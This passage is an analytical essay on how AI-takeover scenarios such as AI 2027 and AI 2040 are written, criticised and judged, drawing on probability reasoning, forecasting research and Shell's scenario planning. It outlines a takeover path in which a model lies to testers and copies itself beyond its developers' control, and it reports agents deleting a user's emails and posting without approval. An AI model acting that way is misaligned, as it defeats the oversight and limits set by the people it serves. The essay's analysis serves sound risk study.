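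Kokotajlo conceded a gut feeling that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and said the team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. That is a good reason to leave things out, but readers can't tell whether a missing event was left out for brevity or assumed not to happen. A sentence explaining why the second-best AI company built no defences would have added little length.

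More than a year later, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh complained of the same imbalance in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Extinction scenarios, Kaveh wrote, devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and so does secretly preparing a worldwide attack. The longer the preparations take, the more chances people have to notice them, and the more incompetence the writer has to explain.

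### A wise America by stipulation

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by contrast, is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices and assumes that it does what the writers recommend, Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals still have to behave believably, including by trying to thwart America when it suits them.

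The hardest test of this rule is China's agreement to a joint system for regulating AI. In the story, a run of alarming AI developments convinces Washington that things are getting out of control, but analysts keep warning that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone. The president proposes a deal, and China accepts because its leaders have much the same fears about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

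Since neither country trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The writers estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Each side can also destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own by doing so.

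The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Many of the critics found the deal implausible, for better reasons than "China would never agree".

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the deal attracts China with what Washington would refuse to give away, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Each side can use inspections to check whether the other is cheating, but inspections can't settle which country gets to be ahead.

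Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China would think it was losing. Its writer puts China about eight months behind in AI models but ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Such a rising power may see no need for one of the most invasive treaties in history. One of the scenario's writers replied that the argument would be significantly undermined if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that America would then have more reason to want a deal.

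The same critique raises a less obvious problem with competence. In the scenario, a dispute breaks out in 2031 over a Chinese company's new training method. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, then agree to ban the method. The critic notes that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, yet the international body that runs the system keeps making wise decisions. The writers stipulated that America would be wise, but not that a body including China would be, so it is unclear whether those decisions are a forecast or a hope. The writers seem to have extended their assumption of wisdom to people who were supposed to behave naturally.

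A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog found a similar gap. The scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. But the deal also slows America down, so China could gain by signing and then cheating even if the secret project never won.

Other readers had trouble with the American side. One told the AI Futures Project that politicians treat AI and China as unrelated subjects, and wondered why a frightened government wouldn't take over the AI companies, given that the United States once banned alcohol. The stipulation covers this objection, but readers still feel it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collected dozens of responses and reported that many people struggled to tell the predictions from the recommendations. The project published a supplement to explain which was which. Anyone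 who stipulates good behaviour should probably make that distinction in the story itself, at the point where the behaviour occurs.

Mowshowitz answers doubters that political deals often look impossible until someone signs them. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in government payments. This is a fair reply to people who say that nothing dramatic ever happens, but it gives no particular reason to expect this deal, since most deals that look impossible presumably never happen.

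Not every sceptic's real objection was political, either. Lee found the whole plan so implausible that he didn't know where to start. But he saw the divide as between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't, so more believable diplomats would not have won him over.

### What people actually did in 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of writer appeal to experience, and Kendiukhov lists several blunders that he says are true to the best of his knowledge. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her real email account, where it began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Another agent inside Meta posted an answer without approval, and an employee who followed its bad advice briefly gave colleagues access to data they were not supposed to see. Amazon acknowledged that attackers could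 get two of its coding assistants to run certain commands without human confirmation.

Two of his most striking examples are older. In 2019 OpenAI published an account of a coding mistake that had reversed a model's reward. While the team slept, the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says that he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" in a memo and that human resources reprimanded him for his concerns.

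In most of these cases, someone made a mistake, noticed it within minutes or hours, and stopped it, with little lasting harm. The cases are good evidence that clever people at rich companies do careless things, but weak evidence that the same people would ignore a clear warning for months, as takeover scenarios usually require. Aschenbrenner's story is much closer to that, although it is his own account of a dispute with his former employer.

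Other responses have been competent. In 2026 Anthropic did not put its powerful Mythos model on general release. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog took this as a sign that AI companies may not be able to profit from their strongest models. Governments can also act quickly. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Mowshowitz thought the American government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

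That case is awkward for both camps. If a scenario had shown officials pulling a leading company's best models off the market, critics would have said that no American government would do it. But the models were back 19 days later, and the Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the president's order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The officials noticed a problem and had the power to act, but it is still debatable whether they chose well.

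Relations between America and China have been similarly mixed. In mid-September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* doubted that the two presidents would agree to a slowdown but did not rule it out. Later that month, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had set up talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This is more cooperation than many critics of *AI 2040* would have expected by 2026, but it is still very far from opening data centres to each other's inspectors.

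A scenario in which everyone blunders would therefore fit these two years badly, and so would one in which everyone responds well. Anthropic held back a model in the same year that Meta's alignment director lost control of an email assistant. A mixed record like this can still leave room for a disaster, because the chance of at least one failure grows as the opportunities for failure add up.

### Five mistakes or one cause

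Suppose that five safeguards stand between a misaligned AI and a catastrophe, and that each fails 20% of the time. They might be the company's own tests, its safety committee, an outside regulator, the security team's monitoring, and a plan for shutting the model down. The catastrophe happens only if all five fail. If the failures are independent, so that one tells you nothing about the next, the probability is

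$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about one in 3,100. This is the same kind of sum that Marcus used to dismiss *AI 2027*, and a reader who watches five people make five unrelated mistakes is doing a rough version of it in their head.

Now suppose that organisations differ. One in five is lax, and each of its safeguards fails 60% of the time. The other four in five are careful, and theirs fail 10% of the time. The average safeguard is exactly as reliable as before:

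$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$$

But the probability that all five fail is now

$$0.2 \times 0.6^5 + 0.8 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.0156$$

which is about one in 64, or some 49 times higher. Nearly all of this comes from the lax organisations. Within one of those, all five safeguards fail about one time in 13.

The difference builds up with each failure, because every failure makes it more likely that the organisation is one of the lax ones.

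| Safeguards that have already failed | Chance that the next one fails, if failures are independent | Chance that the next one fails, if some organisations are lax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 55% |
| 3 | 20% | 59% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% |

Laxness here is a common cause that makes several failures likely together. Commercial pressure or a shared belief that the AI is safe could have the same effect.

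The common cause also makes it more likely that none of an organisation's five safeguards fails. The chance is 33% if failures are independent, but 47% in the mixed world, because most organisations there are careful. So even many examples of sensible behaviour don't refute a story about one organisation where everything goes wrong, though they do refute a story in which every organisation is lax.

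The factor of 49 depends on invented numbers, and nobody has measured the real failure rates at AI companies. It depends especially on how much the two kinds of organisation differ. If each safeguard fails 40% of the time at a lax organisation and 15% at a careful one, the average is still 20%, but all five fail together only about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

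Even so, five mistakes are more credible when they share a cause that the reader has seen at work than when nobody explains them. Without an explanation, the reader has to accept a one-in-3,100 coincidence. If the writer shows that this company is one of the lax ones, the reader only has to accept some bad luck.

A competitor's launch on Friday can explain why Judith Pell, the regulator, approves a model the day after reading that it lied to its testers. The same deadline can explain why the company's testers cut their programme from six weeks to two, why the safety committee meets by phone without the full report, and why the security team puts off checking who has access to the model. The reader should see this pressure early, when it does little damage, so that it doesn't look like an excuse the writer invented for the disaster.

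The cause also has to explain why each safeguard fails. A launch date can explain why a company and a nervous regulator cut corners, but not why a foreign intelligence service noticed nothing, or why engineers at a rival firm, who would want the launch delayed, kept quiet about a fault they had found. The writer needs another reason for those failures, or has to let the intelligence service and the engineers act.

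## How much detail to give and how to state the likelihood

Judith Pell's decision to approve a model that lied to its testers is easier to believe if a rival is launching on Friday, the minister has called and her predecessor lost the job. But each of these details also makes the story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to be true. Most readers and many professional forecasters don't notice this.

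### The conjunction rule and the conjunction error

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. This is the conjunction rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

"The regulator approves the model" must be at least as likely as "the regulator approves the model and a rival launches on Friday", because every future in which both happen is also one in which the regulator approves. This is true even if the launch makes approval much more likely.

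People make a conjunction error when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the best-known example. It describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". When the description was just "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone got it right. People seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda and reported that as a probability.

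In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. In a similar test on 245 students, half estimated the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

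However, each forecaster saw only one version. Some people in the first group may not have thought of Poland, and learning of a plausible cause is a good reason to raise an estimate. The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the test doesn't prove that any one forecaster would have rated the longer story more likely after seeing both.

Some people make the error even when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age to a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. A believable link between cause and effect therefore seems to cause much of the error, which is a problem for scenario writers because they spend most of their time supplying such links.

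Another of their experiments closely resembles the Pell scene. Students read about John P., a businessman under police investigation, and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Some saw "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. Others saw the same sentence with a motive added, that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% of them did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and isn't the first thing a reader would think of. These conditions are also a decent guide to writing a believable scene.

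A reader who learns about Pell's deadline may sensibly decide that regulators approve bad models more often than the reader had assumed. But then the reader's estimate for "approves for some reason" must also rise, and it must be at least as high as the estimate for "approves because of the deadline".

People worried about AI knew about this problem long before *AI 2027*. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that futurists might write "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". He thought learning to catch the error in a side-by-side comparison was only a superficial fix. Few scenarios give readers the shorter claim to compare.

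### Events that are easy or hard to imagine

A story can also raise an estimate just by getting someone to picture the event. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for college football's defending champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's season record.

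Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this did not raise their estimates further. So a vivid scene might raise a reader's estimate even if the writer gives no reason to expect the event.

Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when someone later offered it.

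The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. If that's right, trying and failing to picture something should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues found this in a 1985 experiment. Imagining a disease raised people's estimate of their chance of catching it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and lowered it when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

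Takeover scenarios often include things that are hard to picture. *AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher running at about 50 times human speed, and other stories end in nanotechnology. Readers who try to picture this and can't may finish the story thinking a takeover is less likely than they did before, even if they found no mistake in it. More detail about the strange part could make this worse. A writer may do better to show it through things readers can already picture, such as a hospital administrator whose password has stopped working.

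Replacing a strange route with a familiar one would only make the scenario more persuasive. Whether a person can picture a weapon is almost no evidence of whether an AI could build it. If the writer thinks the strange route is likelier, the change makes the scenario a worse forecast.

The imagination effect also doesn't always appear. *A Terrible Future*, a 2019 study, found that imagining future terrorist attacks did not make people think terrorism was riskier. People's ratings of how realistic their imagined attacks were did not correlate with how much risk they perceived. One explanation the study offers is that the news had already given everyone a clear picture of a terrorist attack, so imagining one added little. The same may be true of takeover stories for an AI safety researcher who has read a dozen of them, but probably not for an official reading their first.

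Writers also can't assume that showing what happens to one family is always the easiest way to help readers imagine a scenario. *I Can See Clearly Now*, a 2020 study with 840 participants in its climate section, found that the gap between how easily people imagined the consequences for themselves and for society varied with the kind of disaster. None of these experiments used an AI takeover, so applying their results here is an inference.

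### What happens when experts consider many scenarios

Having people consider several scenarios, so that no single vivid story misleads them, can make their probability estimates inconsistent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for the break-up of Canada, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on the website Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

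Each future seemed more likely to the experts once they had imagined it, but they didn't lower their estimates for the other futures to compensate. They also raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen, so the exercise made their forecasts less accurate.

The people Tetlock called foxes, who are open-minded, self-critical and suspicious of grand theories, were the worst affected. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, but hedgehogs were protected because they dismissed the odd scenarios. According to Steve LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, the error was worse for experts than for educated non-specialists. It was also worse when the scenarios had more detail and when they described change instead of the status quo. An open-minded AI researcher reading a detailed story about the end of human control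 fits this description closely. However, LeCompte calls the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy limited.

Someone who notices that their probabilities add up to 158% can divide each one by 1.58, which lowers a 16% chance of a takeover to about 10%. The total is then 100%, but the takeover estimate will still be too high if the exercise inflated exciting outcomes more than dull ones. When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

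Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament in which scenario training helped somewhat. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, gave some forecasters about 45 minutes of this training. It taught them to generate more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Others got probability training, which included looking up how often similar events had happened and averaging several estimates. A third group got no training.

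Forecasters with scenario training were slightly more accurate than those with no training and slightly less accurate than those with probability training. Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). For people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

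The training covered several things at once, so it is unclear whether the warning about totals was what helped. The questions were also much easier to settle than questions about AI takeover. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and the average question stayed open for 102 days. Forecasters could look up how often prime ministers leave office, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to work out a similar rate.

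### Ten likely steps, or twenty unlikely routes

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so it will probably not come true, even though a reader who checked every step would have agreed with all of them. At 80% per step, which still sounds like a good bet, the result is

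$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Now suppose there are twenty different routes to a takeover, each with a 1% chance, and that only one of them can happen. The probability of a takeover is

$$20 \times 0.01 = 0.20$$

A story about any one of these routes would have a 99% chance of being wrong. A critic could correctly call each of the twenty stories very unlikely, and the chance of takeover would still be one in five. That a particular story will almost certainly not happen is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the danger. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probability by means of scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

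Adding the routes works only if no two of them can happen together. If they were independent and could overlap, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

If twenty scenarios each had a 1% chance and all depended on a single common cause, so that they happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one happening would be just 1%. Commercial pressure can therefore make one scenario more believable, by explaining why five safeguards fail together, while making a long list of scenarios add less to the total probability than it seems to. A writer can also lengthen the list by changing the country or the weapon, but the original scenario's 1% then has to be divided among the variants.

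Readers are bad at adding up the probabilities of separate causes. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told all 390 participants that each person had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read nothing about separate causes. A second read that seven kinds of flea could carry the infection, and a third also saw the probability for each kind, such as 8%.

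Across seven main experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people judged an outcome less likely when they saw the small probability of each way it could happen. Earlier research had found that listing the ways without numbers often makes an outcome seem more likely. So a writer describing twenty routes to AI takeover could raise or lower readers' estimates of the risk by choosing whether to print "1%" beside each one.

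### Whether *AI 2027* takes advantage of the error

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* is persuasive because people love concrete, vivid scenarios but are poor at estimating probabilities from them, and he compared it to the Linda problem. He called it a "house of improbable longshots" held up by narrative technique, and complained that it neither analysed other scenarios seriously nor gave probabilities for its main steps. He liked the appendix on when AI will write code better than any human. By his reading, only one of the three forecasts there gave even a 50% chance of this happening by 2027, and he objected that the main text reflected none of this doubt.

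He has a point about the missing numbers. *AI 2027* describes events month by month without giving how likely its writers thought each one was, and the experiments on floods and Poland suggest that some readers will overestimate the likelihood of the whole scenario. But those experiments used single sentences, and no experiment seems to have measured how *AI 2027* affects readers' estimates.

Marcus's own calculation has the opposite fault. His figure of one in 26 billion treats eight steps at 5% each as independent. Yet he also wrote that everything later in the story rests on AI agents becoming great at research by the end of 2025. If the later steps depend on that one, they should become much more likely once it has happened. Keep his 5% for the first step, and suppose that each of the other seven has a 60% chance given the ones before it:

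$$0.05 \times 0.6^{7} \approx 0.0014$$

That is about one in 700, or some 36 million times his figure. The 60% is as invented as his 5%, so the result is no better as a forecast, but it shows that his figure is so small almost entirely because he assumed independence.

He also treated a late step as a failed one, even though he wrote that if one long shot doesn't arrive on time, the entire timeline "is moved back". A takeover in 2034 would prove the *AI 2027* timetable wrong, but it would still be a disaster. Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look impossible if the critic chooses enough steps. In 2015, a description of what actually happened in 2020, as detailed as *AI 2027* is about 2027, would have had a probability of almost zero.

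Kokotajlo and colleagues write that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so they chose to be concrete even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures. They say that filling in the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that it lets people check years later who was right. As evidence that this approach can work, they cite a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs.

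The argument about checking is good, and Marcus's essay is an example. Because *AI 2027* gave a date for AI agents that are great at helping with AI research, he had to say why he doubted it, and anyone can compare both predictions with what happened. If the warning about powerful AI had been vague, both sides could have claimed success. But a list of correct predictions means little without a count of the wrong ones and some idea of how surprising the correct ones were at the time. Such a list also doesn't show how likely the remaining steps are.

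This defence works much better for some kinds of detail than for others. Anyone can check a date, a training cost or a committee vote, but nobody will ever check whether the president is troubled because politicians are used to flattery followed by betrayal, as in the passage Marcus quotes. That detail helps absorb readers and might help them understand what the president does next, but it doesn't give anyone a way to show that the writers were wrong.

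Noticing missed questions also benefits mainly the writers. They know which steps they argued about and which they added just so that something would happen that month, but readers see the same confident prose for both. So Marcus can be right about the effect on readers while Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about the value of writing the scenario. For a writer deciding what to cut, the details worth keeping are those that could turn out to be wrong in a way that matters and those that explain why the next event follows.

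### Putting numbers on a scenario

Scenario planners often leave out probabilities on purpose, but anyone offering a forecast should include them. Words are a poor substitute for numbers, because "quite possible" can mean a 10% chance to one reader and a 70% chance to another. A takeover scenario should include a probability for the specific story, one for the whole class of outcomes it belongs to, and one for each main step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

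Here is how that might look for the Pell story, with invented numbers and a deadline of the end of 2035.

| Main step | Chance, given the steps above it | Futures left, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a model capable of a takeover | 50% | 5,000 |
| The model pursues aims its developers did not intend | 30% | 1,500 |
| Testers catch it lying and a regulator approves it anyway | 20% | 300 |
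| It copies itself to computers its developers don't control | 40% | 120 |
| Humans cannot take back control | 30% | 36 |

The outline of the story, with any regulator on any day of the week, has a probability of 0.36%. The probability that a regulator called Judith Pell does all this on a Tuesday is too small to be worth reporting.

Suppose the writer also puts the chance of a takeover by any route at 6%, or 600 futures out of 10,000. Only 36 of those involve a regulator who ignored a warning. In the others, perhaps the tests missed the lie, or the company used the model internally and never asked for approval. To be consistent with the table, the estimate must be at least 0.36%, to include those 36 futures, and at most 15%, because every takeover of this kind needs a capable model with unintended aims, and only 1,500 futures contain one. A critic can now see that the writer is claiming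 40% of the futures with such a model end in takeover, and may think that far too high while accepting everything else.

There is some evidence that counting futures works better than giving percentages. In another version of the heart attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, and 65% made the conjunction error. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. Only 11% did when they first had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The error was much harder to reduce in the Linda problem, so counting may not work as well for a story full of characters.

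It would be sensible to write down the 6% before drafting the story, since imagining the story may raise the estimate. The writer should also estimate the chance of no takeover separately and check that the two add up to 100%. The outcome needs a definition clear enough that someone who could see 2035 could say whether it had happened. "Humans lose control of AI" is too loose, since the European Union and the International AI Safety Report define loss of control differently.

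Readers who see 0.36% may still apply it to takeovers in general. Karmarkar and Kupor's participants knew the total but still judged the outcome less likely after seeing the smaller numbers. Putting the 6% first may help, but a writer should ask a few test readers what chance of takeover they infer from the scenario.

The numbers will also need updating as events unfold. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman), which describes a method from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends breaking scenarios into the forces that drive them and the signals that would show a scenario is happening. The signals become questions with definite answers, a crowd of forecasters gives probabilities, and these feed back into the scenarios. For the Pell story, one question might be whether any regulator will approve a model by 2028 after tests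 have found it lying.

In the invented numbers, if a company builds a model capable of a takeover, the chance of the Pell story doubles to 0.72% and the chance of any takeover doubles to 12%. The early part of the scenario has then come true, but the rest is still very unlikely to happen as written. If the regulator then reads the report and refuses approval, the Pell story can no longer happen, but the company still has the model.

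## How scenario planners earn the trust of decision-makers

A careful estimate of 6% is useful only to readers willing to think about the scenario. Business planners ran into this problem long before *AI 2027*. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell foresaw an oil crisis and described it to their managers in detail, but most of the managers carried on as before.

Companies that use scenario planning develop a small set of contrasting futures and test their plans against them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the French government, the American military and RAND in the 1950s. Shell brought it into business. Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that, to get the attention of its most senior executives, Shell turned to Pierre Wack, a former magazine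 editor interested in Eastern mysticism who had headed planning at its French subsidiary. Wack gave his own account in *Scenarios* (1985).

### Accurate scenarios that few managers acted on

By 1971, Shell's long-range studies had concluded that buyers would soon be competing for Middle Eastern oil, and that the Gulf states would limit production instead of pumping enough to meet world demand. The company's normal planning system covered only the next six years and assumed that existing trends would continue.

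Wack's team began with four scenarios: one with no surprises, one in which oil-producing governments tripled the tax they took, one with slow economic growth, and one with a shift towards coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top managers couldn't base any decision on them.

Planners in this position often conclude that managers can't cope with uncertainty. Wack didn't believe that, because Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. They had geological surveys and similar sites to guide those decisions, whereas the scenarios only identified obvious uncertainties.

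The team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within a few years, so it would do better to raise prices than to keep expanding production. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. This is similar to giving Judith Pell a reason to approve the model, except that Shell's planners were looking for the real motives.

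In September 1972, the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the first, an oil shortage arrived around 1975, and the scenarios differed in how governments and companies dealt with it. In the second, there was enough oil. The planners included these scenarios mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for their existing plans to work.

The best known of these is the "three-miracles" scenario. First, exploration had to succeed everywhere. Shell's own staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region taken separately. If the regions were independent, even three of them would all succeed only about 3% of the time:

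$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

Producing countries also had to use up their reserves to suit their customers. Since there would be no spare capacity, the world had to get through the period without a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected rise in demand. Managers who had never thought of their own expectations as a scenario could now see that they were relying on a bad one.

This got the attention of top management, which extended scenario planning to Shell's central offices and larger companies. The next tier of managers sat through unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios.

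### What changed in 1973

Wack's team had aimed to write scenarios that it wouldn't be ashamed of when it later compared them with events. Wack decided that this was the wrong aim, because managers make decisions using their own mental picture of how the world works, and a scenario that doesn't change that picture will be "like water on a stone". The new aim was to get managers to question the picture and build a better one themselves.

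The 1973 scenarios looked much like the 1972 shortage scenarios, but the planners now treated the shortage as certain, with only its date and size in doubt. They also explained what it would mean for each part of the business. They told the managers who found and produced oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions. They told those who refined and sold it that their industry was about to become slow-growing, so a year or two of rising demand would no longer absorb the excess if they built too much.

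Many managers still wanted to expand because the economy was booming. For them, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late. It typically took 5 years to bring a new oil facility into service and 15 to pay it off. The planners didn't believe either scenario, but managers could use them to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too early, which was a sensible question for a manager with a refinery to build.

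Arab producers imposed their oil embargo in October 1973, and Wack says it convinced any managers who still had doubts. It is therefore hard to know how much the new scenarios would have achieved without the embargo. Wack was also describing work he had led, twelve years later, and we can't compare Shell with an otherwise identical company that kept the old scenarios. His account of the 1972 failure is better evidence than his account of the later success, because he had little reason to invent a failure.

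In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the scenario researchers Paul Schoemaker and Shardul Phadnis offer another explanation for the failure. They blame the small group of planners in London for not involving enough of Shell's leaders. Senior managers had more ownership of later scenarios, which were far more influential, though perhaps less farsighted. Even then, Shell had to train people and redesign its whole planning system before the method became established. If Schoemaker and Phadnis are right, a published AI scenario is at a serious disadvantage from the start, because most of the officials who read it had no part in making it.

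Someone writing an AI scenario can still use the method behind the three miracles. The writer could describe a future in which nobody ever approves a dangerous model and list what has to go right, instead of arguing that Pell would approve one. For example, every company's tests have to catch every model that lies, every regulator has to read the annex, and no company can use an untested model internally.

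This technique needs some care, because Marcus also used it against *AI 2027*. The list is fair only if the writer looks equally hard for causes that would make several safeguards succeed at once and causes that would make them fail at once.

### The eight stages of the standard method

Most scenario planners now use a version of intuitive logics, a method that grew out of the work of Wack and the American futurist Herman Kahn. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight stages. The examples here are invented.

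1. The group chooses an issue, such as whether a regulator can keep dangerous AI models off the market until 2035.
2. It lists the driving forces that could affect the issue, such as foreign competition and the regulator's budget.
3. It groups the forces into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. Each cluster leads to one outcome, such as how many models a year the regulator approves after they fail a test.
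4. It writes two versions of each cluster, leading to "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. These might be no such approvals and five a year.
5. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain they are and how much they matter, and keeps the top two.
6. It combines the two extremes of one cluster with the two extremes of the other, which makes a grid of four futures.
7. It adds a short description to each future.
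8. It turns each description into a story that explains how that future comes about.

The group starts judging plausibility at stage 4, long before anyone writes a scene. If the group can't imagine the regulator approving more than five failed models a year, none of the final stories will include fifty such approvals, and readers of the finished set won't see what the group ruled out.

Planners ask for plausible outcomes because they think asking for probable ones would keep people's ideas too close to what has happened before. This works only if people treat "plausible" and "probable" differently.

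### How people decide that a scenario is plausible

People seem to judge plausibility largely by what they already know and have experienced. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Walton and others, in which participants in scenario planning judged scenarios by "what has gone on before" and by their own experience. They also cite Chinn and Brewer, who found that people compare a statement with whatever they already know, from solid facts to a gut feeling about how things work. Work by Schmidt-Scheele and others supports the same general account.

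Judging a scenario by past experience makes sense for oil or house prices, which have a long history. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so readers have to compare it with something else. An official might think of past regulatory failures and an engineer of past software failures, and both could reason well from the wrong comparison.

Many potential users never judge a scenario's content at all. Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo*, interviewed 22 people at 20 Swiss electricity companies about the energy scenarios they used. The interviewees knew of nine scenario studies on average, but 13 of the 22 had used three or fewer. Most relied on publishers, colleagues or trade associations to send them new studies and didn't search for any themselves.

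The publisher's name mattered a great deal to interviewees. They tended to trust organisations that had produced scenarios for years, such as the International Energy Agency, Shell and BP, and took a publisher's reputation as a sign that its scenarios were legitimate. They knew and used scenarios from research institutes least. Only one had looked at the list of experts behind a scenario. Most thought publishers slanted their scenarios towards their own view but weren't bothered by it, and one said of Shell's that "at least I know where they come from".

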